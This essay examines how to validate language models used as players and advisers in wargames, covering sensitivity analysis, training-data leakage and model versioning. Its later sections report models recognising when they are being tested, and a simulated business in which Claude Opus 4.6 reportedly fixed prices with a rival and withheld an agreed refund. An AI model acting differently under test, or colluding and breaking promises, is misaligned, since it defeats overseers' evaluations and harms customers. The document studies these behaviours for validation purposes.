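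A designer might try to restore these qualities with a prompt, such as an instruction to play a vain general who has forgotten half the briefing. The results with pacifists and sociopaths suggest that this may not work, at least with older models, and Payne's games give some reason to doubt it with newer ones. One of his leaders was a cautious, intellectual president and the other was an unpredictable premier who liked dramatic gestures, yet Payne reports that each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played. He reasonably uses this to show that the Cold War setting hadn't determined the results, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants a model to imitate a particular commander.

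League and Dawson agree that games between models provide much more evidence about the models than about how people would fight, but they argue that machine decision-making is worth studying too. They expect teams of people and AI systems to make a growing share of decisions, and they would widen Panda and Reddie's definition from "human cognition" to "decision-maker cognition". Their example is a wargame about the starship's crew in *Star Trek*, which could hardly leave out the android officer Data.

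The two sides agree more than their argument about definitions suggests. Panda and Reddie accept that the games can teach researchers about "machine psychology", and League and Dawson don't present them as forecasts of human behaviour. Payne says that simulation is a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. His result is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 becomes more dangerous in scenarios with deadlines, but very weak evidence that a human president would, because no people played his game.

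A study of AI advisers can test the adviser itself instead of a stand-in. A ministry that wants to know what its own adviser would recommend in a crisis can query it many times under many conditions, which nobody can do with an enemy admiral. The test has to use the actual system because, as Jensen and colleagues warn, a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain versions they tested. Testers may not even know which model a foreign government's adviser uses.

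To represent a staff accurately, a game must also capture how often people accept the adviser's recommendations. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a person will accept or reject the advice. Suppose an adviser recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises. If the staff accepts one in ten of those recommendations, it will make threats on the adviser's advice in 2% of crises; if it accepts half, it will do so in 10%. A game in which the model gives the orders itself can't measure that acceptance rate. To measure it, the organisers would have to give the adviser to human players and record how often they overrule it.

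## How do you run a sensitivity analysis when an input is a prompt?

The escalation studies differed in goals, menus, models and wording all at once, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered. The standard way to answer this kind of question is a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change a simulation's inputs and measure how much the output changes. But the usual methods assume that every input is a number, and a player's briefing is English text.

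### The standard methods, with numbers

The simplest method is to change one input at a time and hold the rest fixed. Suppose a missile carries both a radar seeker and a heat seeker. The enemy can jam the radar, release flares to fool the heat seeker, or do both. Suppose also that the missile hits 60% of the time when the enemy uses one countermeasure or none, and never hits when the enemy uses both.

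Jamming and flares together defeat the missile every time. But an analyst who starts with neither and adds each one separately sees no change, so neither countermeasure seems to matter.

Morris screening detects many interactions and non-linear effects by testing each input from several starting points. The analyst picks a random setting for every input, then changes the inputs one at a time, keeping each change, until every input has changed once. The effect of each step is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. The analyst then repeats the process from other random settings. An input with large effects is important, and one whose effect varies a lot between repetitions probably interacts with other inputs or acts non-linearly.

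Morris screening requires few model runs. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), r paths through p inputs take r × (p + 1) runs. Ten paths through RAND's 18-dimensional combat model would take 190 runs.

Sobol indices give a more exact answer by dividing up the output's variance, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average. The first-order index is the share of the variance that an input X explains by itself:

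S = Var( E[Y | X] ) / Var(Y)

Y is the output, and E[Y | X] is its average for a given value of X while everything else varies. The total-effect index also includes every interaction that involves X:

T = E( Var[Y | all inputs except X] ) / Var(Y)

To calculate the total-effect index, the analyst holds the other inputs fixed, measures how much Y varies as X changes, and averages that variation over the other inputs' settings. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) applies the first-order index to models of how hot people feel, and *SSRCA* (2025) applies the total-effect index to simulations of many individual agents.

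If the enemy uses each countermeasure half the time, independently of the other, the four combinations are equally likely. Their hit rates are 60, 60, 60 and 0, which have a variance of 675. The average hit rate is 60 without jamming and 30 with it, and those two averages have a variance of 225. Jamming's first-order index is therefore 225/675, or one-third.

To find jamming's total effect, the analyst calculates the variance it causes with and without flares, then averages the two. Without flares, jamming changes nothing, so the variance is 0. With flares, jamming lowers the hit rate from 60 to 0, a variance of 900. The average is 450, which divided by the total variance of 675 gives a total-effect index of two-thirds. The difference between this and the first-order index of one-third is due to the interaction between jamming and flares, which one-at-a-time variation missed.

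Computing Sobol indices takes roughly r × (p + 2) runs, and r is often in the thousands. With r at 1,000, the 18-input model would take 20,000 runs. Analysts with a slow simulation often fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation, and analyse that instead. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol indices only to modellers who can run their simulation at least enough times to build an accurate emulator.

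### Wording has no scale

The Morris method divides the change in a simulation's output by the change in an input. This works when a hit rate rises from 50% to 60%, but there is no measurable distance between "hold the strait" and "keep the strait open". Sobol indices need a probability for each value of an input. An intelligence officer could defend the claim that an enemy will jam half the time, but nobody can say how often a briefing would be worded with "hold" instead of "keep open".

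It is also hard to guess which changes in wording will have little effect. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) used ChatGPT to decide whether each resident of a simulated town would stay at home during an epidemic. Changing "know about" the virus to "aware of" in the prompt made no significant difference, but changing it to "learn about" made residents more cautious. The researchers had predicted both results, since news of a virus may be more worrying than something people already know. But they ran each version only five times, so the first result is weak evidence that synonyms are safe in general.

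A paraphrase can change whether a simulated policy seems to help or harm. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used three language models to simulate 224 people who inject drugs, each under two housing conditions, and tested whether the effect of housing on each person kept the same direction when the prompt was paraphrased. For overdoses, the directions matched for all 224 people with DeepSeek v3.2, 49% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% with GPT-OSS-120B. For injecting in public, DeepSeek was the least consistent, at 75%. A change from no effect to a small one also counted as a mismatch, so the mismatches weren't all reversals. Still, a team can't assume that a model that is robust for one outcome will be robust for every other.

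Layout can matter as much as wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every player was given the same description of its character, as a strategic player who wants to maximise its score. Pairs of GPT-5.2 players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bullet list instead of a paragraph. The same change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek v3.2.

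A wargame with several model players needs sensitivity tests on the whole game, because testing one player alone can underestimate or overestimate the effect of a prompt change. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a change in the prompt's layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple scripted opponents. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the same change cut cooperation from 98% to 23%, probably because each copy reacted to the other's betrayals. DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive when it played itself than when it played the scripted opponents.

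The measured sensitivity also depends on which output the validator records. In a simulated social network, Ye and colleagues rewrote GPT-5.2's character descriptions from bullets into prose. The agents took the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but chose the same target only 55% of the time. If a similar change to a wargame prompt left a commander always ordering an attack, but often in a different place, a validator who recorded only the type of order would report almost perfect stability.

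The language of the prompt may also affect the results. League and Dawson want to know whether models escalate more when players write to them in Mandarin or Russian. They cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues in which models gave more regime-friendly answers in the languages of countries that tightly control the press. Those answers weren't strategic decisions, so the effect on a wargame is unknown.

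These factors can interact, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three models, four characters, three languages, two goals and two ways of making moves give 144 versions of a game. Playing ten paraphrases of each version ten times each would take 14,400 games.

### How much wording and model choice matter in crisis games

Researchers have measured some of these effects in military scenarios, mostly with older models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models on the Taiwan Strait crisis that Lamparth and colleagues had used with human experts, but let the models write their own recommendations. It automatically scored how much the replies differed in meaning, from about 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones.

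Each of the five models produced recommendations that differed in substance when given the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. In one reply, GPT-4 advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. In another, it advised spending $200 million on automated defences for the fleet and authorising non-lethal force against the Chinese militia.

The researchers then set the temperature to zero and gave four OpenAI models 20 paraphrases of the briefing. For three of the models, paraphrasing caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. These results are more modest than the abstract's claim that paraphrasing can cause more inconsistency than random sampling does. Changing the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised had a larger effect than paraphrasing did.

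These results are still a good reason not to rely on a temperature of zero. That setting makes repeated runs of one prompt look consistent, but an exercise designer who words the briefing slightly differently may get different advice. The score has a weakness when used for wargaming, because it measures how far two texts differ in meaning, and two quite different plans might both avoid a war.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found that the choice of model had a large effect. In each game, a single model ran all six fictional nations in an air war lasting 14 turns. Drinkall ran 30 games with each of three models, split equally among the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East.

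| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per game | Games with at least one such strike |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

The region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes. It did affect strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. Gemini chose 1.8 times as many of these in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. With only ten games per model in each region, smaller effects would have been easy to miss.

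Drinkall acknowledges that the prompts and the list of actions probably had a substantial influence, but did not vary them. Half of the 30 available actions were military strikes, and the listed targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. The experiment is decent evidence that the three models behaved differently when given this list. It can't show whether LLaMA would still have been the worst with fewer strikes to choose from, or whether any of the models would have proposed bombing a hospital if the list hadn't included one.

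### Treating paraphrases as a sample

A designed experiment can replace the missing scale. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the paraphrases in a test as a random sample from all the acceptable ways to write the prompt, much as a pollster treats 1,000 voters as a sample of the electorate. Statisticians call a variable sampled this way a random factor. The experimenter wants to know how much results vary across paraphrases, not how any particular paraphrase performs.

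The model is a fixed factor, because a college that plans to use Claude needs results for Claude. The choice between a menu and free-form moves is also a fixed factor. Researchers should report results separately for each model and move format. If one model escalates in 80% of games and another in 10%, the average of 45% describes neither model.

Suppose the outcome is 1 if a game escalates and 0 if it doesn't, and the variance is 0.04 between paraphrases and 0.16 between runs of the same paraphrase. These numbers would fit a model that escalates in about 28% of games overall. The standard deviation between paraphrases is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2, so one ordinary wording might produce escalation in 8% of games and another in 48%.

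With V paraphrases and R runs of each, the standard error of the estimated escalation rate, meaning its typical distance from the true average over all wordings, is:

√( 0.04/V + 0.16/(V × R) )

More runs shrink only the second term. Each of the following designs uses 1,000 games:

| Paraphrases | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 |

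An analyst who ran one prompt 1,000 times and used the ordinary formula would calculate a standard error of only 0.013, because the formula ignores the choice of prompt. The analyst would report a margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points, when the real margin is about ±39. Running ten paraphrases ten times each lowers the real standard error to 0.075 with a tenth as many games.

Messing found the same problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of AI answers. With one AI judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence intervals were reasonably reliable at 100 comparisons. At 2,000, they contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result of one setup.

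The experimenter has to estimate the two variances from a pilot study. Taking the variance of the average results for each paraphrase overstates how much paraphrases differ, because, as *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) explains, the average for each prompt still contains noise from its runs. With four runs per paraphrase in the example, the observed escalation rates would have a variance of 0.04 + 0.16/4 = 0.08, twice the true figure. A mixed-effects model, which estimates fixed and random factors together, separates the variance between paraphrases from the variance between runs. The US standards agency NIST has published guidance on these methods in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

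A pilot is necessary because the variances depend heavily on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. In Messing's study of AI judges that rate whether chatbot answers are safe, the choice of judge explained 44% of the variance in the average rating, while prompt wording explained less than 0.5%. An exercise with an AI adjudicator might therefore gain more from adding a second AI judge than from testing more paraphrases of the prompt.

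The paraphrases also have to mean the same thing. Messing discarded one version of a multiple-choice test because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%. For a wargame, the designers could list the facts, goals and permitted actions that every version must contain, and have someone who hasn't seen any results check each version against the list.

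Real orders from players are the best sample for testing a translator that turns orders into simulation inputs. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists variations that testers of military systems should consider, including jargon, typing errors and mistaken assumptions. O'Brien suggests testing pairs of prompts that differ only by a typing error. He doesn't expect identical answers every time, and thinks variation may be harmless if the system never switches between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

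### Separating the goal from the menu

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of one model in one scenario. The players would either set their own goals or receive them from the game, and would either write their own moves or choose from a menu, which makes four versions of the game. League and Dawson would run this study first because it is cheap and because escalation is the most consequential finding so far about AI players.

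Running all four versions matters because the goal and the menu might work together, like the jamming and the flares. Suppose the experiment produced these invented escalation rates:

| | Free-form moves | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | 10% | 20% |
| The game assigns the goals | 25% | 90% |

Adding only the menu raises the rate by 10 points, adding only the assigned goals raises it by 15, and adding both raises it by 80. A researcher who started from the top-left version and changed one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

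With ten paraphrases of the scenario, each played ten times in each of the four versions, the experiment would take 400 games. Because every version uses the same paraphrases, a wording that raises escalation equally in all four doesn't affect the comparison. If wording effects are equal across versions in this way, and the variance between runs is 0.16, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average menu effect of 11 points. To have the same chance of detecting that the menu's effect depends on the goal, the effect would have to differ by about 22 points between goals.

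The wording of the goal needs separate attention because it appears only in the games with assigned goals, so its effect doesn't cancel out when they are compared with games where players set their own. An instruction to "settle the dispute on your terms" might produce more escalation than one to "obtain a favourable settlement". If the effects of goal sentences vary as much as those of the paraphrases in the earlier example, a study with only one goal sentence would have a standard error of about 0.2 for the effect of assigning a goal, however many games it ran. Using ten would reduce that to about 0.075.

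The results would apply to only one model and one dispute. League and Dawson would later test whether their findings hold for other models, which seems essential given how much the models differed in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What a robustness audit adds

A team that tries many prompts can also choose the one that gives the answer it wants. Messing cites a study of language models that label text for researchers, in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. A wargaming office could do the same by accident if it kept adjusting a briefing until the simulated enemy seemed to behave sensibly.

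Ye and colleagues propose an audit for claims based on simulations. Researchers first write down the claim they want to make and list the features of the simulation that could affect it. Before the runs, they record which features they will change and what must stay the same. Afterward, they report how far the results moved and limit the claim accordingly. They then class the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

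The audit separates changes in the situation from changes in how it is presented. If an AI commander escalates more when the enemy has twice as many ships, that may be a finding about the crisis, and the report should say which force ratios it covers. The result depends on the software if the commander escalates more because its briefing has bullet points. A deadline could be either kind of change, depending on whether the study is about time pressure.

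Ye and colleagues want studies that make stronger claims to undergo stronger audits. A study that looks for ideas only needs to show that its result doesn't come from a single prompt, run or model, while one that recommends a policy needs the most testing. They wrote the audit for simulations of human social behaviour and excluded simulations whose agents represent states, so a crisis game between governments would need its own list of features to vary.

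Testing many variations is expensive, and Ye and colleagues accept that no study can test everything. Messing's results suggest that testing a few gets most of the benefit. In the study of safety ratings, using three prompts and three AI judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using the full set of combinations and repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

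### A stable answer can be wrong

Sensitivity analysis can rule out a module without any data about real commanders. If paraphrasing the prompt without changing its meaning moves the escalation rate from 10% to 60%, at least one of those rates is wrong, and nobody can rely on either. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the module is valid, because a player that launched nuclear weapons in every game would show no variance and would also pass.

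League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Adding paraphrases of the prompt doesn't help if the same bias affects the answers to all of them. Testing other models may reveal a bias peculiar to one developer, but models trained on much of the same text could share that bias.

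Researchers can find such a bias only by comparing the model with something outside it, and sampling prompts carefully makes that comparison more powerful. Suppose the model in the earlier example escalates in 28% of games and human teams would escalate in 8%. With 48 human teams, as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited, and ten paraphrases run 100 times each, researchers would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference. If they used all 1,000 runs on one prompt, their chance would be only about one in six, even if they already knew how much results vary between paraphrases.

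## Can the tested model be held fixed and tried on cases it has not read?

Comparing a model with human teams or with history is informative only if the model hasn't read the answers, stays the same after the test, and behaves in the test as it will in the exercise. Missile testers can mostly take these conditions for granted, because a missile has no access to the results of earlier firings, changes only when engineers change it, and flies the same way whether or not it is being tested. A validator of a language model has to check all three.

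### France always invades Russia

In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran with AI players, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened in the game. A validator who scored the model on whether it did what Napoleon did would have given it a perfect score, although the model may only have been repeating a story that appears many times in its training text. League and Dawson don't say how many games they ran. If they ran five, the true invasion rate could still be as low as 55%.

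They compare this to research from MIT and Boston University in which models did worse on familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, which suggested that the models were "reciting" more than "reasoning". *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives a simple example of the same weakness. One model could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31, which takes the same steps but is much rarer in print.

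The weapons-testing manual bans validating a model with its training data, which would rule out almost any well-recorded war as a referent for a simulated commander. Past wars are otherwise an obvious choice. Drinkall mentions WarAgent, a system that replays both World Wars with language-model players.

Even a partial memory of an outcome can improve a model's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats leaked knowledge as a pull on the model's forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose a well-informed analyst would have given a surprise attack a 20% chance the day before it happened. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, gives this forecast an error of 0.8² = 0.64. If a faint memory pulls a model's forecast halfway to the truth, from 20% to 60%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.4² = 0.16.

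Leakage therefore distorts scores most when an outcome surprised people at the time and later writers covered it heavily. Pearl Harbor is one such case, as are many others that a staff college would want to use.

### Telling the model to forget

The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "use only what was known before December 1941". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, telling them to answer resolved questions from forecasting tournaments using only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the topic closest to wargaming.

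Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is using knowledge of later events. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, models specially trained to reason avoided mentioning later events 98.8% of the time, yet their remaining gap in Brier score was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067).

Ludwig and colleagues had similar results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it the first half of each description in a sample of 10,000 congressional bills, and it completed 344 word for word. When they told it to ignore information from after each bill was introduced, it still completed 330. With news headlines, a similar instruction increased exact completions from 60 to 73.

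Some of the gap in the forecasting study may have a cause other than memorisation, however. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, so none could have read an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because models know more about the months close to the end of their training. Comparing a model's scores before and after its training ended can't prove whether it had memorised the earlier answers.

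Zhang and Stadie add a comparison model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the tested model's average error rises from 0.10 on events before its cut-off to 0.20 on events after it, while the comparison model's rises from 0.18 to 0.22. The comparison model could not have seen the outcomes in training, so its rise of 0.04 must come from harder questions or more outdated knowledge. The remaining 0.06 of the tested model's rise is the estimated leakage, meaning the effect of having seen outcomes in training. This works only if both models' knowledge becomes outdated at about the same rate, and a weak comparison model will make the leakage estimate too high.

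Using tests like this, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five models that the simpler check had flagged. This is mildly reassuring about recent events, which had little time to get into the training text, but much less so about older ones such as Napoleon's campaigns.

Validators also need a sensible baseline to compare a model's accuracy with. GPT-4o was right 91.2% of the time when predicting whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always answering "no" would have scored 92.6%. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives models only a date and asks what happened to the economy. It likewise finds that models with no way of knowing the outcome don't score 50%.

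### Disguised and altered histories

A designer can also remove the names from a historical case. For their nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues had experts generalise situations from the scholarly literature until they no longer described a particular historical case. A model might still recognise a well-known crisis from its structure, but removing more detail leaves less of the original case to compare the model with.

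A briefing can give away the outcome even if every fact in it comes from before the event. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulates companies through fifty years of technological change. Its 1990 briefing highlights a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the European physics laboratory. That proposal led to the World Wide Web, but few people in 1990 would have singled it out. A briefing for late 1941 with three paragraphs on Pearl Harbor's defences would have the same fault. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds that questions written afterwards are often too specific for anyone to have asked at the time. One way to guard against this is to choose the facts by a fixed rule, such as including every item from that week's intelligence summary.

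League and Dawson want to start with the exact historical record and change it a little at a time until the model stops following history. Combining this with a disguise would help to separate recitation from reasoning. Suppose a test produced these invented invasion rates:

| | Named as France and Russia | Disguised countries |
|---|---|---|
| Situation as in 1812 | 100% | 70% |
| Main reasons for invading removed | 95% | 15% |

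With disguised names, removing the reasons to invade lowers the invasion rate by 55 points, so the model does respond to the situation. With the real names, the rate falls by only 5 points, which suggests that the names prompt the model to repeat the familiar story. The real names also carry legitimate information about Napoleon's character, so recitation may not explain the whole difference.

Nobody knows what Napoleon would have done in the altered world, so the test can show whether the model's decisions change in a sensible direction, but not whether they are right. League and Dawson expect that giving the model more detail about the game state will make it less likely to recite what it has read. The same experiment could check this.

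### New events and unpublished games

A model can't have read about events that happened after its training. *FutureSim* (2026) replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. The model receives each day's news articles, cannot search the live web, and must answer 330 questions whose answers became known during those months. For 229 of the questions, no run of any of the top four models gave the correct answer, so there was little sign of memorised answers.

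This test is usable only for a short time, because any model trained on text from later in 2026 may have read the outcomes. It also produces few of the cases that wargamers need, since a few months contain hundreds of news stories but perhaps a handful of serious military crises.

A module that can search the web needs extra protection against leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used a filter to remove search results that revealed later events, and reports that it caught 320 of 341 leaks. The other 21 reached the model. In a game that depends on one decision, a single leak could invalidate the test.

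Unpublished wargame records are more promising. Ludwig and colleagues require "no training leakage" when a language model is used to predict, which means the test cases must not overlap with the training data in a way that improves the score. Confidential documents can meet this condition if the researcher can show that they never became public. A defence organisation may have decades of suitable games in its archives, though it would have to check that no published article or memoir revealed the results.

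Sending those records to a commercial model could spoil them for later tests, since the developer may use them in training. Ludwig and colleagues prefer models with published weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training. The organisation can run such a model on its own computers, and the weights can't reflect anything written after their release.

Their framework also lets a researcher draw test cases at random from a complete archive. This gives a fair estimate of how the model performs on that archive, even if the model has read some of it. Random sampling doesn't help much with a simulated enemy, because a sample of famous crises would show how well the model handles famous crises, and the exercise is about a crisis that hasn't happened.

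### Using a small sample of human games

Ludwig and colleagues treat simulating people as an estimation problem, in which researchers use a small sample of human responses to correct the model's errors. Suppose a model plays 1,000 versions of a crisis and escalates in 40% of them. Human teams play 50 of these versions, chosen at random. They escalate in 15 (30%), while the model escalates in 22 of the same 50 (44%). The model's rate is 14 points too high on these 50, so the corrected estimate of how often human teams would escalate across all 1,000 versions is 40 − 14 = 26%.

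If the model escalated in all 15 games where the human teams did, plus seven others, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. Using the human games alone, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and the organisers would need nearly 80 such games to match the corrected estimate. If the model's choices were unrelated to the human teams', this simple correction would increase the standard error to almost 10 points. Adding the model makes the estimate more precise only if it tends to escalate in the same situations as people.

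This estimates how people like those players would behave in the game, and the estimate carries all the distortions of human wargames. It also estimates the error of one model, so a new version would need a new check.

### Which model played the game?

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which an AI played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers in an Arctic crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the AI only as "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0", which could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and each of those names has covered more than one release. GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT when the report came out in June. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) gives 13 February as its last day there, although programmers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

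Naming the exact model doesn't help if the model is no longer available. Payne named the three models in the nuclear games he published in February. One was Claude Sonnet 4, and Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that requests for it through Anthropic's API would fail from that date. Anyone can still download Payne's code and run it with a newer Claude, but that would test a different model.

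Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models "for ongoing and comparative studies". The company has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again. Its notice periods can be short. On 19 February, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Haiku 3 on 20 April. OpenAI's standard API also stops accepting requests for a model on the model's shutdown date.

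Giabbanelli (2026), in *A Guide to Large Language Models in Modeling and Simulation*, warns that some hosting companies silently forward requests for a retired model to another one, instead of returning an error that would alert the user to the change. A general name such as "GPT-5" also refers to whatever model the developer is running under that name at the time. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt changed from month to month without an announced update. Names that include a date are safer, and Giabbanelli says that Anthropic currently guarantees the same weights and behaviour for each one.

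The module can change even if the model doesn't. Many modules search a store of documents, such as enemy doctrine or messages from earlier in the game, and add relevant passages to the prompt. If someone adds a new intelligence report, or the search returns five passages instead of three, the model playing the commander gets a different prompt. To hold the module fixed, its owners have to freeze the documents and the search software as well as the model, prompts and settings.

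### Why the same input can give a different order

A stochastic simulation gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so an analyst who keeps the seed, inputs and software can normally replay a battle exactly, down to which missiles hit. The analyst can also add two fighters and rerun the battle from the same seed, which removes much of the luck from the comparison.

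Setting a language model's temperature to zero removes the random draw, but its output can still vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, if a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

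A language model does billions of such calculations, and different hardware or software may do them in a different order. If "north" and "south" are almost equally likely to be the next word, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word. Some hosting companies also store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Giabbanelli notes that this alone can make outputs diverge even with the same prompt and seed, and that services that share requests among several hosts may send the same prompt to a different host each time.

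A quick check can miss this because some services save recent answers and return them when the same prompt arrives again. A tester who repeats an order five times in a minute may get five copies of one answer. Testers should turn this feature off or leave time between runs.

Average accuracy can also hide unreliability. Giabbanelli compares two models that are both right 80% of the time over 20 runs of 100 decisions. If the models translated orders, the first might get the same 80 orders right in every run. The second might have an 80% chance of getting each order right each time, and so would get only about one order in 100 right in all 20 runs. A user could learn which orders to avoid giving the first model, but this wouldn't work with the second because it could get any order wrong.

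If exact repetition is impossible, the organisers can record everything the module writes and feed the recording back into the host simulation. This reproduces the original game for use in an audit or a dispute over who won. It can't show what would have happened if Blue had sent two more fighters, because the recording contains only the module's responses to the original moves.

### A local copy or the strongest model?

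Running the model locally prevents unannounced updates and retirements, and it keeps classified scenarios off a developer's servers. The owners also control the hardware and software, so they can remove most sources of variation between runs. But League and Dawson point out that the newest commercial models can't be run locally, and those may be the ones decision-makers use. They suggest studying how much local and commercial models differ.

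The choice should depend on what the module is for. A study of a ministry's commercial AI adviser has to use the same model as the adviser, so its findings may hold only as long as that version lasts. A module that translates or plays the enemy in training only needs to pass its tests, so an older local model that passes is usually better. If that model is also smaller, it may be easier to test on historical cases, since *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that larger models tend to memorise more.

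### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Even a frozen model given fresh test cases may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models would do so 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than the older models tested from the same company.

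These models were asked directly, so the scores measure how well they can recognise a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a lower bound, because it may recognise one without saying so. Recognition can affect behaviour, though. The study cites experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

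If a model can tell that it is being tested, its scores could be wrong in either direction. A model acting as an adviser might point out legal problems more carefully in a test than in an exercise, or a model might behave worse because it treats the consequences as unreal. Validators can reduce this risk by using recorded exercise messages, with their typing errors and half-finished orders, instead of neat test questions.

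Validators can then ask the model to tell the validation transcripts from the exercise ones. The same model should have produced both sets, because *EvalDetectBench* found that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Validators also need to try several ways of asking, since some questions worked well with one model but left others close to guessing. A score near 50% would be reassuring, but it would not prove that the model behaves the same way in validation and in exercises.

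### A leader who knows it is a game

Using a model to simulate a leader raises a separate problem, because the exercise is also a game. The model could behave the same way in the test and the exercise, so that its test scores are accurate, and still play as if nothing were at stake. Human players also know that nobody will die, so this problem matters most when a study uses the model to represent a real leader.

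Wargames provide little direct evidence. In one version of their games, Rivera and colleagues told the models that "this is purely a simulation" with no effect on human lives. Neither this nor any other change to the prompt significantly altered any model's average escalation score. But the models date from 2023, and the ordinary version already had fictional nations choosing from a list of actions, so the extra sentence may have given the models little new information.

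A business simulation gives more reason for concern. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water with a rival and failed to pay a refund it had agreed to. According to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6*, researchers at Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. But it had also been instructed to do whatever it took, which could explain its ruthlessness even if it hadn't worked this out.

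In the Arctic game, the AI was if anything too restrained. Wolfe reports that it never made a direct nuclear threat and that Russia experts found it more measured than the Kremlin. Its prompt included an explicit penalty for escalation. In both cases, the instructions explain the model's behavior at least as well as its awareness of being in a game does.

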